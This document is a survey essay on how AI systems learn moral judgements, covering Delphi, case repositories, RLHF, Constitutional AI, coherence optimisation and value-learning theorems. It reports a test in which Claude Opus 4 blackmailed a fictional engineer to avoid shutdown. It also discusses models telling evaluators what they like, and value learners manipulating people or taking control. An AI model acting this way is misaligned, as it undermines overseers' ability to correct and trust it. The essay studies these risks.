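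Jiang and colleagues say they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements. But they used Delphi to select the most morally positive sentences for a program that writes stories, and other researchers used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful acts. In these uses, Delphi's predictions determined what another system produced. Talat and colleagues seem right that calling Delphi descriptive doesn't remove the need to ask whether its verdicts are good.

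### Checking verdicts against a principle

The researchers later tested Delphi against the general principle that everybody has the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 statements of rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted it as evidence of bias each time Delphi disagreed with one.

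Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the prompts. It disagreed with about 6% of those that described people by wealth or social class, such as "homeless people", and with none that described them by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording can be read as a claim about the rights people have in practice, so some of the errors may not have been moral ones. Delphi still disagreed with some prompts about homeless people and people from North Korea, which the researchers attribute to biases in the data.

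To reduce these errors, the researchers collected new judgements about questions that Delphi had answered badly on its public website. They trained an improved version, Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7% of the original prompts and 0.1% of the reworded ones. The new training data still consisted of verdicts about cases, but the researchers chose the cases with justice in mind. This is a good way to fill gaps in a collection, but it won't reliably remove a prejudice that all the crowdworkers share, because crowdworkers also supplied the new verdicts.

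A third version, which the researchers call a hybrid, used principles directly. It broke an act into parts, produced paraphrases of it, and collected Delphi's verdict on each. It added verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then marked which verdicts logically conflicted and searched for the overall judgement that best satisfied these constraints. In the researchers' example, shooting a bear is negative and saving your child is positive, and the system rates shooting a bear to save your child as neutral.

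Jiang and colleagues present this as a step towards Rawls's later view that ethics must "work from both ends". It also makes the reasoning easier to inspect, because a user can see which verdicts the system discarded. But several of the verdicts come from the same underlying model, so they may all share the same mistake, like the many versions of the verdict about headaches.

### Building a collection of precedents

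Courts also rely on earlier cases, but they explain why a precedent applies. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed something similar for AI systems, in which a collection of cases and judgements would help to determine how a model should respond to a new request. They meant it to supplement written policies, not replace them. It has four steps:

- Researchers collect a small set of real or realistic questions in one field.
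- Experts discuss which features of each question affect how an AI system should respond.
- A language model writes new versions of the questions in which those features vary.
- Members of the public judge possible responses to the questions and correct badly written ones.

Feng and colleagues illustrated the process with legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and in August 2023 held six online workshops with 20 people, most of them practising lawyers in Britain and the United States. In one question, a mobile game company sells its users' data and shows them adverts, and its owner asks for a legal strategy. The experts considered five kinds of response, including refusing to answer, giving general advice, giving specific advice that cites laws, and asking for more information. They said their choice would depend on factors such as whether children play the game,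 where the company operates, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

GPT-4 then varied these features one at a time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company. Crowdworkers rate how appropriate each kind of response is, and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question.

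This improves on a bare collection of verdicts because the experts have to name the features they think matter, and others can then question whether they do. The method resembles Kamm's, but it doesn't depend on a single person's reactions. The judgements are also stored separately from the model, so people can read and correct them, and a developer could use the same repository with different models.

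The hard part is deciding which precedent a new case resembles. A question about a game for children resembles one about a game for adults in most respects, but the difference in age may be decisive. To give that difference the right weight, the system needs something close to a principle about protecting children. If Dancy's holism is right, varying one feature at a time may not reveal how the features interact. Feng and colleagues describe a process and give examples from it, but they don't show that a model with access to such a repository behaves better than one without one.

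### Turning written principles into training data

Developers already use human verdicts on a large scale. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good responses for a model to imitate, then rank several of the model's responses to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Yi and colleagues point out that this gives a great deal of power to the people who rank the responses and those who write their instructions.

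In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces much of this human work with a list of written principles, or "constitution". The model writes a response, criticises it using a principle, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised responses. The model then picks the response in each of many pairs that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train the reward model.

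The principles therefore affect the model's behaviour through a very large number of judgements about particular responses. In the standard method, people make these judgements without necessarily having a principle; here, a model makes them by applying a stated one. This is an advantage because anyone can read the principles and object to them, whereas nobody can review the unstated reasons behind thousands of rankings. But if the model misunderstands a principle, it may misapply it in every comparison. The errors will then agree with one another, so more comparisons won't expose them.

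Misunderstanding is likely when principles are vague. Yi and colleagues note that governments and other organisations have published over 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, many of which ask for things like respect for human dignity without explaining what this requires in practice. The guidelines can also conflict. Complete transparency, for instance, makes a system easier to attack and so less secure. Even a simple instruction can go wrong, as when a robot told to clean a room throws everything out. Examples would help in each case, because they show what the principle's author meant.

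Written principles have some effect even without further training. Yi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Deep Ganguli and others, in which adding a request for fairness to a model's instructions somewhat reduced social bias in its answers. The method depends on the model's ability to understand the request, so it works poorly for small models.

A model may also give the right answer to a moral question and then act differently. Yi and colleagues recommend testing both what models say and what they do, because training on human preferences encourages models to give answers that evaluators like. A model might judge a prejudiced remark wrong but still write one when asked for a story. Testing only its moral judgements would miss this, just as readers could not tell from Jefferson's remark about Newton that Jefferson owned slaves.

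### Revising principles as well as verdicts

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that developers already do something like what Rawls and Daniels recommended. Developers start with many conflicting human opinions, filter them, introduce principles, test the model on difficult cases and correct it. Background theories, such as findings about framing, could also give developers a reason to discount some of the verdicts they collect.

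Brophy's main criticism of Constitutional AI is that the principles change the model's responses, but an unacceptable response doesn't change the principles. The model can interpret them with some flexibility, which he compares to the US Supreme Court reinterpreting the Constitution without amending it. He would prefer principles that carry a lot of weight but remain open to revision. He gives Rawls's example of the principle that whatever the majority wants is just, which may seem plausible at first but has to give way when a majority wants to take away a minority's freedom of conscience.

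This criticism applies to a single round of training. Developers could examine a model's worst verdicts, rewrite the principle responsible and train the next model on the new version. That would be mutual adjustment carried out by people. If a model could instead revise a principle whenever it conflicted with the model's own verdict, the principle would do little to correct mistaken verdicts. But if only developers can make revisions, the result will depend on which verdicts they find unacceptable, so Brophy is right to ask for a legitimate procedure.

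Brophy argues that current methods are too superficial, citing a test from May 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The test is good evidence that training a model to be harmless doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour under pressure. It is weaker evidence for his remedy, because the principle against blackmail was not wrong, and revising the principles until they fitted everyone's verdicts would not by itself have made the model follow them.

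Yi and colleagues also propose Equilibrium Alignment, a method based on reflective equilibrium. Developers would give a model a set of high-priority universal principles, and the model would learn other values from its interactions with users. The principles would limit the effect of prejudice in users' judgements, and those judgements would adapt the model to different cultures and situations. This division of labour is sensible, but it departs from Rawls by giving principles priority. Yi and colleagues expect the combination to produce the fairest decisions, which assumes that the developers have chosen the right principles.

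### What training for coherence can achieve

Neither Brophy nor Yi and colleagues specify how to compute the mutual adjustment they describe. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a method in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which they present partly as a formal account of reflective equilibrium. Earlier formal models used a handful of sentences with fixed logical relations, whereas theirs uses a language model to measure how well any set of answers fits together.

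They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to them. Suppose we ask which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on French fries. There is a 30% chance that the answer to both is mayonnaise. Otherwise, the person is equally likely to use mustard or something else on burgers and, independently, equally likely to use ketchup or something else on fries. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise for burgers, at 35% against 30%, and so is ketchup for fries. But the chance of mustard and ketchup together is only 17.5%, so mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers.

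With many questions, there are too many combinations of answers to check. Qiu and colleagues instead pick one question at a time, have the model answer it again given all its other current answers, and repeat. In one experiment, they used this method with a small model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems, without giving it any correct answers. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from about 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. It was often higher partway through, so continuing to increase coherence can lower accuracy. On separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

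They also prove a result about why this might work. It concerns a procedure that uses some correctly labelled answers and penalises sets of answers that a "prior" considers improbable. The prior is a probability distribution over complete sets of answers, such as the one a language model provides. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, the theorem guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that

accuracy ≥ average accuracy under Q − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) + √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))) × (H(Q) − KL(Q‖P))

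Here N is the number of labelled answers, P is the prior, and Q is any distribution over sets of answers that we want to compare with the result. H(Q) measures how spread out Q is. KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P approximates Q, and is zero when they are identical.

Let Q be the process that generated the correct answers. The choice of the prior P affects only the last term, so the guarantee is strongest when P approximates Q as closely as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a vast amount of text is the best approximation available.

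They acknowledge that the theorem holds only for very small values of δ, so it concerns the worst outcomes and not typical ones. They also note that it shows only which prior gives the highest guaranteed minimum, and that another method might do better in practice. They have not compared their method with the alternatives, and they only conjecture that training for coherence alone, without labelled answers, achieves the same result.

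### Coherent prejudice

The condition on the prior is especially important in ethics. In mathematics, the many mistakes in a model's training text mostly differ from one another, while the correct answers fit together. People's moral mistakes often fit together too. If the writers of the text shared a prejudice, a model that approximates their judgements well will assign a high probability to prejudiced answers. The theorem does not guarantee that these answers are morally right, because a model can closely match what people say and still be wrong about morality.

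Suppose we ask a model whether each of ten groups deserves equal treatment. In this invented example, the model assigns a probability of 60% to giving ten prejudiced answers and 30% to giving ten fair ones. The remaining 10% is divided equally among the 1,022 mixed sets, so each gets about 0.01%. Training for coherence would remove a real inconsistency by eliminating the mixed sets, but the most coherent set is the prejudiced one. If the model started with nine prejudiced answers and one fair one, and reconsidered the fair answer in light of the other nine, it would almost certainly replace its only correct answer with a prejudiced one.

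Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a view that is coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories conflict with what the model has learned from its training data. This is a good answer for claims about the world, because the data include much independent evidence about them. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the data are enough to determine a single best equilibrium.

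They also warn about using the prior to instil values. If it differs even slightly from what the developers intended, optimising too hard for coherence can produce arbitrarily large departures from those values. They suggest stopping early or optimising less aggressively.

Their historical example is slavery. They say its conflict with the idea of universal human rights exposed its defenders. But that idea is a moral principle, and a defender of slavery could make his views consistent by rejecting it. Coherence can show that a belief in equal rights conflicts with a defence of slavery, but we need a reason to trust the belief in equal rights more before we can conclude that we should reject the defence of slavery.

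## An AI that infers values: what weight each kind of judgement should get

The problem of choosing between conflicting beliefs also arises for a value learner, an AI system that infers what to aim for from human judgements, choices or statements. Suppose a value learner has to choose between Huemer's world A, which has a million people at well-being level 100, and a population of 10.1 billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The people it learns from accept principles that together imply that the larger population is better, but they also judge that the smaller one is better.

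This is an extreme case, but *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that the underlying conflicts already affect ordinary decisions. A system that helps to allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money has to weigh how long some people live against how well others live, and against people's chances of having children. Eckersley thinks such systems are better examples than self-driving cars, which will hardly ever face a real trolley problem.

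### Why learning from choices doesn't remove the conflict

Eckersley argues that developers can't avoid the conflict by having a system learn from people's choices instead of a written principle, because the choices will contain the same conflict. Suppose Z is the vast population and A+ is Huemer's intermediate world, scaled up to match Z. People may accept both of his steps, from A to A+ and from A+ to Z, and still prefer A to Z. These judgements form a circle, so a system that has to produce a single ranking must overrule at least one of them.

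The system could instead give each answer a probability of being right, but Eckersley proves a limit on how high these probabilities can all be. Every possible ranking contradicts at least one of the three answers, so the probabilities that the answers are wrong must add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a probability of a third or more of being wrong, or 1/n or more in a circle of n comparisons. It would be inconsistent for a value learner to report 90% confidence in all three answers.

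### Setting the problem up as inference

The learner can decide which answer to doubt by using Beckstead's method, treating moral theories as hypotheses and human judgements as fallible evidence. Suppose it considers only two theories. On the total view, the world with more total well-being is better, so Z is better than A. On the threshold view, a life below level 10 adds nothing to a world's value, so Z is worth nothing and A is better.

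The learner starts with even odds and has two pieces of evidence. People accept the principle that takes us from A+ to Z, which is true on the total view and false on the threshold view. They also reach the verdict that A is better than Z, which is true only on the threshold view. The error rate for each kind of judgement is the chance that people would judge as they do if the opposite were true. With invented rates, the results are as follows:

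| Error rate for the principle | Error rate for the verdict | Probability of the total view |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |

In the first row, the principle multiplies the odds for the total view by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the verdict multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The rows use the same human judgements and differ only in the assumed error rates.

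Asking more people doesn't tell the learner what these rates are, because their errors may be correlated.

### Values and errors that produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is more fundamental. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes.

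For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Whatever the learner then does, its loss will be at least half the largest loss possible if the person holds a certain set of values that the learner can't rule out.

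They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These aims are opposites here, but either would explain her call.

The same ambiguity affects the data on populations. Someone who always prefers the smaller, happier population may care most about quality of life and be judging correctly, or may care about total well-being and be unable to grasp large numbers.

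### Why simplicity doesn't help

The learner could prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They show that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, including that the person values nothing and follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, or that the person values only doing exactly what they do.

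Another rival explanation reverses both the values and the planner. Suppose a man rescues a drowning child from a pond. He may want the child to live and act on that desire, or he may want the child to drown and always do the opposite of what would satisfy him. Both explanations predict the rescue, and the second needs only a slightly longer program, so favouring simpler explanations barely helps an AI tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

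Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if people do pursue values through a biased planner, the sensible explanation might also be the shortest, though its reversed version would be almost as short.

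They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some.

Asking people about their own mistakes doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. Looking inside the mind may help more. If we could see that Alice was calculating the odds of winning, we would conclude that she wanted the money, but we would first have to know what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

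Psychological experiments don't supply error rates by themselves either. Caviola and colleagues found that participants' answers hardly changed with the size of the larger population. That is a mistake if the size of a happy population matters, but someone who cares only about average well-being should give the same answer at every size. To count the result as evidence of error, the learner has to assume that the number of happy people matters, and whether it does is part of what the learner is trying to find out.

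### What later work has added

Later research has studied how accurate the assumptions must be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models that include known human tendencies, such as avoiding risk or overvaluing immediate rewards. They report that Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested many such models and found that a wrong model of a person can lead to large errors in inferring that person's values, but that the errors can shrink as the model improves.

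A bias can even be useful if the learner knows about it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they value more, so the learner can't tell from their choice which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the reward they prefer despite the risk.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from data instead of assuming a list of them. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team learned the model of behaviour and the values in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

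Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to produce a perfect model of human behaviour. They work out mathematically how far a person may depart from each standard model before a learner using it draws false conclusions about the person's values. They also cite a finding that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. Such a mistake could easily happen with A and Z, since people who underrate lives near zero are rejecting a different population from the one the learner has recorded.

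All of this work still needs normative assumptions, but it suggests that approximate ones may sometimes be good enough. People often regret giving in to impatience, and that regret is widely accepted as a sign of error. We have no comparable sign that someone has made a mistake about populations, so the error rates in the table would remain controversial.

### When the decision rule matters more than the weights

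Even good error rates would not settle what the learner should do. Suppose A is worth one unit on both theories. The vast population is worth 101 units on the total view, so choosing it gains 100. It is worth nothing on the threshold view, so choosing it loses 1. Suppose also that the learner maximises expected value and gives the total view a probability of only 1%. The expected gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1.00, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The learner therefore chooses the vast population, although it is 99% confident that this is the worse option.

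The learner would make the same choice with every pair of error rates in the table. If the principle's error rate is 10%, the verdict's would have to fall to about 0.1% before the learner chose A. If the vast population were a hundred times larger, the learner would choose it even with a credence of about 0.01% in the total view.

If the learner instead acts on whichever theory is most probable, the error rates can change its choice. It chooses A when the theory favouring the vast population has a probability of 31%, and the vast population when that probability is 69%. But this rule ignores how much is at stake, so it would follow a theory with a probability of 51% despite a 49% chance of losing everything of value.

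Expected value favours whichever theory has more at stake, so it doesn't always favour the larger population. Suppose the rival theory sets a critical level of 10, so that each life at level 1 counts as −9. The vast population is then worth about −91 billion, and choosing it over A loses about that much. On the total view, choosing it gains 10 billion. If we treat one unit of well-being as equally important on both theories, the learner chooses the vast population only if it is more than about 90% confident in the total view.

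### Comparing value across theories

These calculations depend on an exchange rate between theories. The first one relied on the assumption that A is worth the same on the total view and the threshold view, but neither theory implies this. Multiplying every value on the threshold view by 200 doesn't change which choices are best on that view. But it raises the loss from giving up A from 1 unit to 200, so the learner chooses the vast population only if its credence in the total view is above two thirds.

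One could instead make the difference between the best and worst options equal on every theory. With only two options, this amounts to following the more probable theory. But adding a third option with a far larger population would shrink the difference between the first two on the total view, and could reverse their overall ranking. It seems odd for a new option to change how two others compare.

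Eckersley finds a similar problem in attempts to combine goals directly. Fixed weights for total and average well-being that seem sensible for today's population may leave the average with almost no influence once the population is much larger. He thinks more complicated proposals, such as an imaginary parliament in which theories vote, also have some version of the exchange-rate problem. A developer therefore has to choose an exchange rate as well as error rates, and the choice is partly moral.

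### Why stronger optimisation makes mistakes more costly

Theories that disagree about A and Z often agree about ordinary choices. In this invented example, a system can use the same resources in four ways:

| Option | Value on the total view | Value with a critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 50 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| The same people at 55 | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| 10,000 people at 90 | 900,000 | 800,000 |
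| 1,000,000 people at 2 | 2,000,000 | −8,000,000 |

A weak system that can only bring about the first two options does the right thing on either theory. A more powerful system that follows the total view and can choose any of the options picks the last one, which is by far the worst if the critical-level view is correct. The powerful system may understand morality at least as well as the weak one, but it can reach options where the same mistake matters much more.

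Searching more options also makes a system more likely to find one it has badly overrated. If it badly overrates one option in a thousand, it will probably find none among ten options but about a thousand among a million, and it is likely to choose one of those because they look best. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly warns that if a system optimises for an "almost" right substitute for our goal, the result that scores best may be disastrous when judged by the goal itself.

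Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, applies this to well-being. Today, money, education and health usually make people's lives better whether well-being consists in good experiences, satisfied desires, or things like friendship and knowledge. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might have to choose between these theories. It could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy, which would be a great success if well-being consists in good experiences but worth very little on another theory.

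Forethought also offers a model in which the future's value is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors and every value equally likely, the expected product is only about 0.03, and a future that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth is worth nothing. If we averaged the factors instead, that same future would score 0.8. But if the factors do multiply, an optimiser that overlooks one of them could lose almost all of the future's value.

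One response is to optimise less hard. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", systems that treat a top tier of options as equally good instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes the system less likely to choose a freakish option, but gives up some value whenever the highest score is accurate.

### Following a principle or limiting it with verdicts

A developer could have the system follow the best-supported principle even when it conflicts with verdicts about particular cases. This would let the system correct prejudices that nearly everyone shares. If developers in 1850 had built a system on the principle that harm matters whoever suffers it, the system could have condemned slavery even if most of the verdicts in its data were in favour of slavery. People could also read the principle and predict what the system would do.

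But if the principle is wrong, the system will apply the same mistake everywhere. Eckersley thinks it would currently be irresponsible to build in one of the disputed conclusions of population ethics, because there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. A principle can also be prejudiced, or help to justify a prejudice, as Aristotle's did. The system would then be harder to correct, because it would have no reason to take account of objections based on cases.

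Another policy is to let the system pursue a principle only within limits set by strong verdicts. For example, the system could be forbidden to kill healthy people for their organs, or to replace a flourishing population with a vast one, however high the expected value. We may be surer of such verdicts than of any theory, and a limit can prevent a disaster even if nobody knows which premise was wrong.

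However, slaveholders had strong verdicts too, and limits based on them would have protected slavery. Limits on how a system may rank outcomes can also contradict one another, as the impossibility theorems show. Limits on acts are less likely to conflict, because a system can usually obey them all by not acting, but they are still hard to build. Gabriel notes that the most promising technique requires developers to specify every limit in advance and tends to enforce the limits only approximately.

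A few limits of this kind seem sensible for acts that can't be undone, as long as people can revise the limits. A rule against wiping out a population protects people whichever moral theory is true, but a rule that preserves a particular social order may protect an injustice.

### Acting only where theories agree, or waiting

The system could also act only when an option is an improvement according to every leading theory. In the table, this would allow it to raise 1,000 people from 50 to 55, or to create 10,000 people at 90 instead. This rule needs no exchange rate, and supporters of each theory can accept what the system does. The system would give up the option ranked highest on the total view but still achieve 45% of that option's value.

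Often, though, no option will satisfy everyone. Forethought gives the example of settling other star systems. Some environmentalists would regard this as a catastrophe, while other people would see leaving the galaxy empty as a waste of almost everything of value, so doing nothing is also unacceptable on some views. Someone also has to decide which theories count as leading ones. In 1850 the list might have included theories that defended slavery, any one of which could have blocked abolition.

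Under this policy, the system can't leave only the comparison between A and Z undecided, because accepting both steps through A+ implies that Z is better. Eckersley proves that the system must leave at least two comparisons undecided in any circle of this kind, so it would also have to suspend judgement about one of the steps, although each step seems obvious to many people.

The remaining policy is to defer to people and keep options open. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action most likely to be best if that action is more likely than the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Waiting can be worthwhile even if we learn little from it. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of choosing correctly now, and delay would reduce the value at stake by 1%. Waiting is better if it raises the chance of choosing correctly to just over 50.5%.

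The margin should, however, be larger when a choice is harder to reverse. With a fixed margin of 20 points, the learner would act on a 69% credence in the total view without asking anyone. Deferring also has drawbacks. People suffer and die while a system waits, and the supervisors may share the prejudices in its data. Eckersley warns that people often don't question the tools that advise them, and Gabriel points out that a very fast system may have to act before anyone can direct it.

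A system that asks for guidance can also influence the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising what it believes a person values may do better by manipulating the person or taking control from them, especially if the person often acts irrationally. So we can't assume a system that learns our values will defer to us just because it is trying to serve us.

Uncertainty makes a system cautious only if its decision rule leads it to hold back when in doubt. Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain goals will not take power from other agents unless those agents threaten a wide range of goals. But the learner in the expected-value example acted despite being 99% confident that it was making the wrong choice.

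Waiting seems the best of these policies for the choice between A and the vast population, if A's people can go on living well in the meantime. The system could still make improvements that are good on every leading theory. But it would need a way to change both its list of theories and its limits, or a temporary policy could make today's prejudices permanent.

### What people value and what is right

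Even an AI that inferred values perfectly would learn only what people value. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Some people want to harm others. Some expect too little because they have adapted to deprivation, so a system that satisfied their preferences could prolong an injustice.

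Correcting people's factual mistakes and poor reasoning doesn't guarantee better values, since a well-informed, consistent slaveholder might still want slaves. Having the system imitate good people doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to decide who the good people are.

Gabriel also rejects the idea that developers should find the true moral theory and build it in. He thinks it very unlikely that any current theory contains the whole truth, and even if someone found the true one, they probably couldn't convince everybody by evidence and argument. A powerful system that enforced one theory would then be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people can endorse as fair despite their different moral beliefs.

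He considers three ways of finding them. The first is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are a promising example, because some people accept them on religious grounds and others because they promote welfare. But rights against violence have wider support than rights to goods such as health care. Neither kind offers much guidance on how many people there should be.

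The second is to ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. This method doesn't settle the choice between A and the vast population without a further assumption. If the people behind the veil know that they will exist, they will prefer to live in A. If they might never exist, they have a reason to prefer the vast population, because it has room for more people.

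The third approach is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion. This could give the result a legitimacy that a private company's choice would lack. But individuals' preferences are often inconsistent, and theorems about voting show that no method of combining them satisfies every reasonable condition. People who don't yet exist also can't vote, although the choice concerns them most.

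Singer would probably object that a principle's popularity doesn't make it right. Gabriel can agree, because he is asking who may decide how a powerful technology behaves, not which moral principles are true. His concern is a good reason not to let a developer impose a private moral theory, but it is less reassuring about animals and future people, who can't endorse or reject anything. Gabriel recognises that whole societies can be wrong and warns against tying AI too closely to "the morality of the present moment", so he wants any process for choosing principles to allow for widespread moral error.

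On this approach, a value learner that found a convincing argument for the vast population should explain it to people and let them examine it. Its confidence alone would not give it the authority to create that population. If people rejected a sound argument, this restraint could prevent a great deal of good, but without it, a mistaken system could impose its error on everyone.
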